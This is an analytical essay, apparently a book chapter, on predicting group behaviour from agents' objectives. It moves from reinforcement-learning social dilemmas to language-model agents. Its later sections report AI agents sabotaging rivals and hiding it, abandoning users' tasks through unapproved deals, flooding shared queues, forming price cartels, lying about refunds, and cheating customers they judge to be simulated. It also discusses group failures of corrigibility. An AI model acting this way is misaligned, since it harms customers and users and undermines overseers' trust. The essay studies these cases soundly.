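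A fine can raise an agent's adjusted reward while leaving the group much worse off. Suppose one of the poorer agents in the example has α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. Its adjusted reward is 4 − 7.5 = −3.5. If it fines the richest agent, it loses 1 and the richest agent loses 50. Its adjusted reward rises to about −1.3 because it is no longer behind the richest agent, but the group's total falls from 26 to −25. In Harvest, too, the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines, even though it ate more apples.

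Guilty agents avoided these losses in Cleanup, but only when they made up a large proportion of the group. Hughes and colleagues call these agents "quite exploitable". A selfish co-player is not penalized for eating the apples that others' cleaning produces.

The Prisoner's Dilemma helps to explain why the number of inequity-averse players matters. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* shows how inequity aversion changes the game's payoffs. The payoffs for mutual cooperation (R) and mutual defection (P) stay the same, because both players receive equal rewards. A lone defector's payoff falls from T to T − β(T − S), where β is the penalty for having more, and a lone cooperator's falls from S to S − α(T − S), where α is the penalty for having less. With the usual payoffs (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), β = 0.5 and α = 0, the lone defector's payoff falls from 4 to 2. Each player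 now does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. An inequity-averse player who meets a selfish one still does best to defect, because the selfish player will defect.

No choice of α and β can rule out mutual defection, because the penalties depend only on differences between agents' rewards. If nobody cleans the river, every agent receives zero reward and no penalty.

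Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what agents learn first. Guilt works if early training produces several cooperators, which they say happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Envious agents need early defectors to punish, and Harvest has them. This explanation may be right, but it depends on the course of training (level 4) as well as the objective.

### Groups with mixed preferences

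In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave the members of a group different preferences. They used social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. For each agent, they calculated an angle whose tangent is the co-players' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent was penalized for any gap between this angle and its own target angle. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with a target of 45° seeks equal rewards, and one with a target of 90° tries to give everything to others.

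They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total return with its standard deviation, and equality on the usual scale.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch, return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, return | Cleanup, equality |
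|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 ± 102 | 0.90 | −10 ± 12 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 ± 52 | 0.97 | 1 ± 2 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 ± 248 | 0.29 | 564 ± 235 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 ± 236 | 0.95 | 6 ± 7 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 ± 233 | 0.76 | 1,939 ± 561 | 0.87 |

The agents that aimed at equal rewards earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Their target doesn't depend on the total reward, so a group can meet it by being equally poor. Populations of altruists, in which every agent wanted the others to have the apples, had the lowest equality in HarvestPatch. An altruist can meet its target only if another agent takes the reward. Most agents settled into producing apples for others, and a few specialised in eating them, against their own preference. McKee and colleagues had not expected this.

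They conclude that diversity helps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed groups differ from the uniform ones in the average of their targets as well as in their diversity. At 45°, the only average they tested with both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference to the return. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but they found no such significant effect in Cleanup.

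Predictions about individual agents were more accurate. In one successful mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and left more last apples uneaten. The preference therefore shifted each agent's behaviour in the expected direction relative to others in its population, even though a population made up entirely of altruists behaved unexpectedly.

### How much reward agents must share

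A simpler preference gives each agent a fixed share of its co-players' rewards. Willis and colleagues used this in 2025 to measure how strong a dilemma is. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Their measure, the self-interest level, is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate.

In the earlier cleaning example, an agent that starts to clean loses 2, while its four co-players gain 3 each. If every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, the cleaner's reward after sharing changes by −2s + (1 − s)/4 × 12, or 3 − 5s. Cleaning therefore increases the cleaner's reward whenever s is below 60 per cent, whatever the others do.

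Willis and colleagues had to estimate the level for Harvest and Cleanup by training. They started with one agent and added others until there were seven, so that the agents could learn how the game worked. They then lowered s in steps and looked for the largest value at which the group performed close to its best. This was a demanding test because the agents started from selfish policies. The table shows the total reward near the threshold, averaged over five runs.

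| Share kept | Value of own apple relative to a co-player's | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup, so agents must give away roughly 70 per cent of their reward in Harvest and nearly 75 per cent in Cleanup. The best result in Cleanup came when a co-player's apple was worth half as much to an agent as its own. *SocialJax* tested five settings in a separate experiment and also got its best result with this one. This agreement gives some reason to hope that the effect of sharing can be predicted.

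The threshold also depends on where training starts. When the agents began from policies learned alone instead of selfish group policies, they reached cooperation at a slightly higher s than the estimated level, though more slowly. Even with sharing, the seven agents in Harvest at their best collected less together than one agent had collected alone. Once they had a common interest, all of them would have gained if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

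In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the total reward. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give everyone a smaller reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones, and the game only looks like a dilemma. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of co-players did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. This is a failure of premise 1, because they did not learn to pursue the objective they already had. A forecaster who blamed selfishness would have wrongly expected sharing to help.

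### Equal rewards for unequal agents

Preferences that compare rewards can work badly when agents get different rewards for the same action. *Fairness over Equality* tested inequity aversion in the version of Harvest where five agents get 0.5 per apple and five get 1.5. If each picks ten apples, the low-reward agents have 5 and the high-reward agents have 15. With α = 5, a low-reward agent would lose about 28 in penalties, even though all the agents picked the same number of apples.

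In training, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, by contrast, high-reward and low-reward agents fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time removed from the game, which suggests that low-reward agents were targeting them. The social value orientation term was meant to promote cooperation, but it gave low-reward agents a reason to attack because removing a high-reward agent narrows the reward gap.

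To fix this, the paper rescales running totals as it did the two suspects' prison terms, using each agent's own highest and lowest totals so far. With this change, both types harvested, and they no longer differed in time removed. The main comparison also changed how agents get information about each other, so it doesn't show the effect of the rescaling alone.

### Altruism and fairness together

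If altruism produces unequal groups and fairness produces equally poor ones, an obvious remedy is to combine them. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared in 2026 but carries a 2022 conference date, does this with one formula. For two agents it is:

u = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With α = 0.3, ρ = 1 and ten apples to divide, the agent values an equal split at 5 and giving all ten away at 7, so it would rather give them all away. At ρ = 0.2, an equal split is still worth 5, but giving everything away is worth only about 1.7.

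The paper's Cleanup runs used a version of the game where half of all cleaning shots fail. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten pairs with the combined preference, in two pairs with inequity aversion, and in none with selfish or common rewards. As expected, a greater weight on the other agent's return increased cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality spread the work more evenly without changing the total much. But when the weight on the agent's own return was very low, the work became unequal again, much as it had among McKee and colleagues' altruistic agents.

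Inequity aversion alone made little difference in Harvest. Selfish pairs already had an equality of 0.99, because both agents ate quickly and depleted the orchard together. Inequity-averse pairs had an efficiency of 0.43, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.72 for pairs with the combined preference. Each method was run only once, so the small gap between inequity-averse and selfish pairs may be chance. One could still have predicted that a penalty for inequality would have little effect when both agents deplete the orchard equally.

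### Incentives when the rewards change

Agents can also reward and penalise each other directly. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* examines how changing the size of the game's own rewards affects such incentives. In an earlier method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Cooperation becomes the better choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With prison terms as payoffs (R = −1, P = −2, S = −3, T = 0), a token of 1 is just enough. If every prison term becomes ten times as long, the players face the same dilemma, but the token must be worth at least 10.

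The paper's own method, DRIVE, uses differences between rewards instead. An agent whose result is at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If one player keeps exploiting another with these payoffs, the difference is −3 − 0 = −3, so the exploiter's reward falls from 0 to −3 and the victim's rises from −3 to 0. This swap makes cooperating better whatever the other player does, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change that.

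The same paper tested both methods in 20 runs per game while rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. DRIVE maintained cooperation, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. MATE had matched or nearly matched DRIVE when rewards were constant, but when they changed, it continued to do well only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards. In some cases its agents cooperated less than agents with no incentives.

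DRIVE's own weakness is that agents must report truthfully. If all agents stop taking part, they return to the original dilemma. An agent that sends false replies can also get a cooperative neighbour penalised.

### Preferences without access to others' rewards

Most of these preferences assume that an agent can see its co-players' rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents see the others' observations and actions during training, but not their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from their situations. In Cleanup, inequity aversion worked better with these estimates than with the true rewards.

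With true rewards, a strong penalty for having more than others made agents stop eating, because an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. The self-referenced version added an estimate of each agent's future reward. In eight runs with five agents, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The inequity-averse group collected about 12 per cent fewer apples than the most productive group, which had a simple preference for others' rewards and collected 1,530. But in the most productive group, the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

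Yet the same estimate of future reward made cooperation collapse when each agent could see only a window of 15 by 15 squares. Removing the estimate partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents that knew the true rewards made them fail as well. The paper attributes the failures to estimates made from an unfamiliar part of the map, because these can show an inequality that doesn't exist.

The most striking reversal was in Harvest, where Hughes and colleagues had found in 2018 that aversion to having less protected the apples. In the 2026 experiments, seven inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards ended with an average total of −1,935. Each hit lowers the combined reward of the two agents involved by 51, so that loss is equivalent to about 38 hits per episode, or more if the agents also collected apples. The agents either fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting. The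 2018 result was therefore a very poor guide to the 2026 one, but the experiments also differ in group size, learning algorithm, weights and how much of the map agents can see, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

### When a change of objective has a predictable effect

The effect of a known change to the objective is predictable if the change makes one choice best whatever the co-players do, and if the agents can learn that choice. DRIVE meets the first condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so does sharing in the cleaning example once agents keep less than 60 per cent. The forecaster then does not need to know the co-players' policies, just as with two selfish suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Inequity aversion, by contrast, often turns one equilibrium into two, so the best choice depends on what the co-players do. When that happens, premise 2 is false unless "the environment"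 includes what the co-players have learned.

The way researchers chose the weights is evidence against one possible defense of premise 2, that the designers simply chose poor formulas or weights and a well-chosen preference would have a predictable effect. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for α and β. McKee and colleagues settled on a penalty twice as heavy in HarvestPatch as in Cleanup after a series of trial populations. The combined preference uses ρ = 0.2 in one game and 0.6 in the other, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tuned its weights separately for each game and group size. Before each trial, the researchers knew the agents' objective exactly because they had written it, but they still had to train the group to find out what it would do.

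## Language-model agents with shared resources or conflicting tasks

Most of the agents described so far began with no knowledge and learned one game from its rewards. A language model has usually finished training before it plays. Its developer has trained it to predict text and then, with reinforcement learning, to answer questions, write code and follow instructions in settings that seldom resemble the game. The experimenter gives it a written prompt that describes the situation and states a goal, such as making as much profit as possible.

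A language-model agent reads its goal for the game in a prompt, and this goal is separate from the objective its developer trained it on. In Gathering, the reward for apples shaped each agent's network. A language model told to collect apples receives no reward for them, and its network normally doesn't change while it plays. It collects apples only to the extent that its earlier training taught it to follow such instructions.

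A forecaster who starts from "one agent's objective" (level 1) now has to choose between the goal in the prompt and the rewards used to train the model. The prompted goal is easy to read, but it doesn't show how literally the model will follow it or what other habits the model has. Training shaped those habits, but developers rarely publish the rewards they used. Small changes to a prompt can also greatly change behavior. For example, GPT-4o attacked far less often when Masumori and Ikegami called the situation a game.

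### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of whether language models can share a resource. In its fishing version, five agents use a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the agents can then discuss their catches. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tonnes.

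When the lake is full, at 100 tonnes, the five agents can take 10 tonnes each and it will be full again the next month. If they take 12 each instead, 40 tonnes are left, which grow to 80. After a second month at 12 each, 20 tonnes are left and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake by taking 8 each. Each agent has then caught 32 tonnes in total, compared with 120 over a year of taking 10 a month.

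Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested depleted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everybody acted as it did. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most of the models failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. If so, these collapses are poor evidence of selfishness and look more like the failure of untrained agents in Cleanup to learn what the river does. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much better at this kind of calculation. But better understanding does not guarantee restraint. In *OpenSocialJax*, models that could read the rules of Cleanup still cleaned less over time.

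Researchers can train a language model inside the dilemma, so that its training objective is again tied to the game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on moral rules, one of which penalised it for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The model could unlearn a selfish strategy this way, and some of what it learned carried over to other matrix games. A forecaster at least knows part of such a model's training objective, because it is the reward in the game.

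### A queue and a codebase

Anthropic put groups of its Claude models into more businesslike settings. In one experiment from its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

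A simple model shows why an agent would do this. Suppose ten agents share a queue that accepts 10 jobs a minute and picks at random among the requests it receives. If every agent sends one request a second, each gets 1 job a minute. If one agent sends 30 a second while the others still send one, it gets about 7.7 jobs a minute and the others get about 0.26 each. If all ten send 30 a second, each gets 1 job a minute again, but the system must handle thirty times the traffic. If that traffic slows the queue, every agent gets less than 1 job a minute.

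In this model, an agent gains by sending more requests whatever the others do, as long as requests carry no penalty. Flooding is therefore about as easy to forecast at level 2 as stripping an orchard among greedy co-players. The exact numbers, however, come from a single run, and Anthropic does not report how many jobs would have got through if the agents had asked less often. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it expects the result to depend on the language model and its instructions.

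A shared codebase also needs management. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent could propose changes, which had to be merged into the common version. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Agents using the later models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals merged, largely because each kept to its own files. This division of files is somewhat like the Harvest agents' practice of shutting rivals out of a patch, but the coding agents didn't have to exclude anyone. Only Sonnet 5 agents got a high share of their proposals merged while also working a good deal on shared files.

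These agents all had the same task, and they clashed in the codebase because they were bad at working around each other, not because their goals conflicted. Telling them which teams to form, or putting one in charge as chief executive, made little difference, and the games were poor in every case.

### Copies that make the same choice

When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code, whereas 30 people would probably have chosen many different names. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

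That result is slightly odd, because if copies of a model always choose alike, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, an agent that could count on its co-player to mirror it would get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. So similarity doesn't make agents cooperate, even when they would all gain from it. One possible explanation is that the agents knew which round was last, since agents that reason alike would all choose the same moment to defect. This is a guess, because Anthropic reports neither the number of rounds nor the payoffs.

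A single agent is easier to predict if it behaves consistently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the more capable Claude models behave more consistently across differently worded versions of the same situation. Consistency becomes a drawback when many copies run together, because they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain bad decision. If they err independently, an average of three will make it, and ten or more will do so only about once in 2,200 times. If they all decide alike, all 30 will make it 10 per cent of the time. The average is the same in both cases, but a shared system that can withstand three bad decisions may fail when all 30 agents make one together.

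### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In the conflict that Anthropic has documented best, researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, so only one copy could succeed. Each copy had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

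Agents of every model quickly took the others' changes for deliberate interference. They protected their own work and began to sabotage their rivals', blocking access to the server and disguising what they were doing, with methods that became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one stopped taking part
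- by truce, when all three agreed to stand down or on some other solution
- not at all

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their sabotage, left apologies in messages or notes, and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly" and that its peers had acted with integrity.

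The 98 per cent figure describes how episodes ended, so it does not rule out earlier conflict. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent had already won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

If we read the instructions literally, we can give an agent 1 if the program ends up in its language and 0 otherwise. If all three agents stop and let a human choose, each has perhaps a one-in-three chance, for an expected payoff of 1/3. If they fight without end, nobody finishes and each gets 0. An agent that attacks while the others hold back gets 1. Each agent prefers a general truce to a general fight but would do better still by being the only one to fight, so this is a social dilemma by the definition of Hughes and colleagues. It fails the stricter test of Willis and colleagues because the total payoff is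 1 whether all the agents stop or one of them wins.

This calculation makes the fighting understandable, but it applies equally to every model Anthropic tested. Opus 4.6 usually failed to make peace and Mythos 5 almost always succeeded, although both had the same instructions, machines and payoffs. The difference must therefore come from the models' training. Anthropic does not identify which part of the training is responsible, but it suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalate because they fail to consider what the other agents are trying to do.

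The experiment doesn't fully isolate a single agent's habits. All three agents in an episode were copies of one model, so a peaceful Mythos 5 agent always had peaceful co-players. An experiment with one Mythos 5 agent and two Opus 4.6 agents would better separate the agent's habits from the group's influence. If the Mythos 5 agent talked the others into a truce, its habits would matter more than theirs. If it joined the fight, anyone predicting conflict would need to know which models made up the whole group.

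In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents proposed a contest that the best-performing language would win. In one, the agent assigned to Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, and that the agent should not be seen to choose measures that favoured Rust. The two agents assigned other languages lost and handed over the code. This was an admirable way to end the fight, but they gave up the tasks their users had set them because of a deal that no user had approved, so whether it counts as cooperation depends on whose interests one includes.

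### Agents that fix prices

The same problem is more serious in a market, where cooperation between sellers comes at the customers' expense. Anthropic tested this with the Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale prices and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

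A price agreement is itself a social dilemma for the sellers. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and customers buy 90 units a round from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 14, each sells 30 units and earns 120. A seller who drops to 13.99 sells all 90 and earns about 359, while the others earn nothing. If the sellers then undercut each other until all charge 10.01, each earns 0.30 a round. The first seller to cut its price gains 239 in one round but loses almost 120 in every round at 10.01, so two such rounds cancel the gain.

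Theory predicts competition in a single round, but in a long series of rounds both collusion and competition can be equilibria, as tit-for-tat and constant defection can in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which occurs. Anthropic's agents colluded immediately, which is presumably easier for a model trained on text about price wars than for a learner that starts from random prices.

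Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, sees similar behaviour in its vending-machine simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year, managing stock, fees and suppliers, some of them dishonest. In Arena mode, which Futurism covered in February 2026, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs tells each agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

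Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, under these instructions, three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The phrase "whatever it takes" may have encouraged this behaviour, but Andon Labs found much less of it in the next model, Opus 4.8, which suggests that the instructions were not the only cause.

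### What changed when Anthropic removed some training

Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It left this training out for Opus 4.8. Before Opus 4.8 was released, Andon Labs reviewed it in Vending-Bench 2 and found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct.

This is the strongest recent evidence that group behaviour can be predicted from one agent's training. Anthropic identified a cause in the training of individual models and removed it, and the behaviour changed in the expected direction. However, Anthropic found the side effect only after training the model, so it did not forecast the behaviour from the start. The system card also does not describe a controlled comparison, and Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways that could have made it more honest.

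Andon Labs' own account does not support Anderson's stronger claim, in his essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that Claude's lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds in the Arena "disappeared" once the training was gone. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and frequently threatened a price war against agents that broke an agreement. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, but still agreed to the deal and raised its prices for basic drinks by about 34 per cent.

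The misconduct that disappeared was mostly the kind an agent can commit alone, such as lying about a refund. The cartel, which requires at least two agents, may have survived because repeated competition rewards it, or because Opus 4.8 considered it permissible in a simulation that allowed competitors to message each other. Andon Labs noticed that when the model declined to do something unethical, it tended to do so for fear of the consequences, whereas earlier models such as Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

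Removing the training also had a drawback. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless upgrade to its "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a 2026 commentary on the system card, suggests that the same omission may explain why the model is easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the material it reads. Some of its losses had causes other than gullibility. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs limited its reasoning, perhaps because it then ran out of memory less often.

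The improvement did not last in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, tested less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, again lied in negotiations and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it under the name of market stabilisation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Neither account establishes that Anthropic had restored the business training.

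### Who proposes and who accepts

Andon Labs ran Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against each other in five Arena runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. These results suggest that no cartel would form in a market with only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but that there would be a fair chance of one if Fable 5 joined. A forecaster would therefore need to know how all three models behave, not just Opus 4.8, to make a decent guess about whether Opus 4.8 would end up in a cartel.

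Five runs is a very small sample, so Andon Labs turned to its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, Fable 5 would lead by at least this much about one time in twenty by chance. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even allowing for this, its rate of emails about coordination was more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

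Agents don't always keep their agreements. In a later Arena test, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from three different developers, emailed each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This betrayed the other sellers, though the lower price presumably suited customers.

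### From safe members to unsafe groups

Anderson doubts that a developer can make groups of agents safe by training each model well and relying on the habits it learns to carry over to the group. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group can fail to be corrigible, meaning that it does not accept correction from humans, even when each agent in it is corrigible. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model acting alone.

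In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which hackers had Claude divide their operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, then gave the tasks to other Claude agents. Each agent could refuse every request that looked harmful and still contribute to the attack. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because the harm came from how the hackers combined the tasks.

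For most models in Anthropic's experiments, a near-perfect score by a single agent was a poor guide to how a group would vote, though this result concerns competence rather than safety. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while each agent also held some facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of most models voted for the right option only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Mythos 5 groups did so about 85 per cent of the time.

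Training can still affect what groups do. Anderson himself reports OpenAI's view that training its agents as subordinates, which work under another agent's direction, helped cause the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. That failure involved unwanted coordination, not conflict. He also makes fairly specific predictions about the problems that different kinds of training would cause in groups. Agents rewarded for their individual contribution to a group task might exaggerate it or hide their work from each other, and agents trained to compete might learn to exploit others.

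His argument is therefore strongest against the narrower claim that a developer can test a model by itself and assume that groups of it will be equally safe. The turf wars over programming languages are an example. An agent working alone on the same migration would have had nobody to sabotage, so its developer would not have learned how it treats rivals. Similarly, Opus 4.8's honest record in the single-agent Vending-Bench 2 did not indicate that it would accept a cartel in the Arena.

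### Conflicts that researchers built

Many of these experiments had conflict built into them. Anthropic gave three agents tasks that could not all succeed, and Andon Labs told agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their money. Some conflict was therefore bound to occur, and the reported rates don't measure how often agents fight or collude in ordinary use.

The objection is right about the rates. Suppose one deployment in 10,000 gives agents incompatible tasks, and half of those end in sabotage. Sabotage would then occur in one deployment in 20,000, but an experiment that always assigned incompatible tasks would find a rate of 50 per cent. Anthropic's figures estimate only the rate of sabotage when tasks are incompatible. Anthropic based the migration experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so such conflicts do occur, but it does not report how often.

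Models may also behave differently in simulations. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often recognised that they were in one, and Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers were not real. A model may cheat customers more readily if it believes they are imaginary, or behave better than usual if it suspects that somebody is grading it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy, so it won't be easy to make simulations harder to recognise.

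The built-in conflict matters less when researchers compare models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 faced the same impossible set of tasks, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 received the same kind of offer to fix prices. The models in each pair responded differently, and researchers had not scripted those responses.
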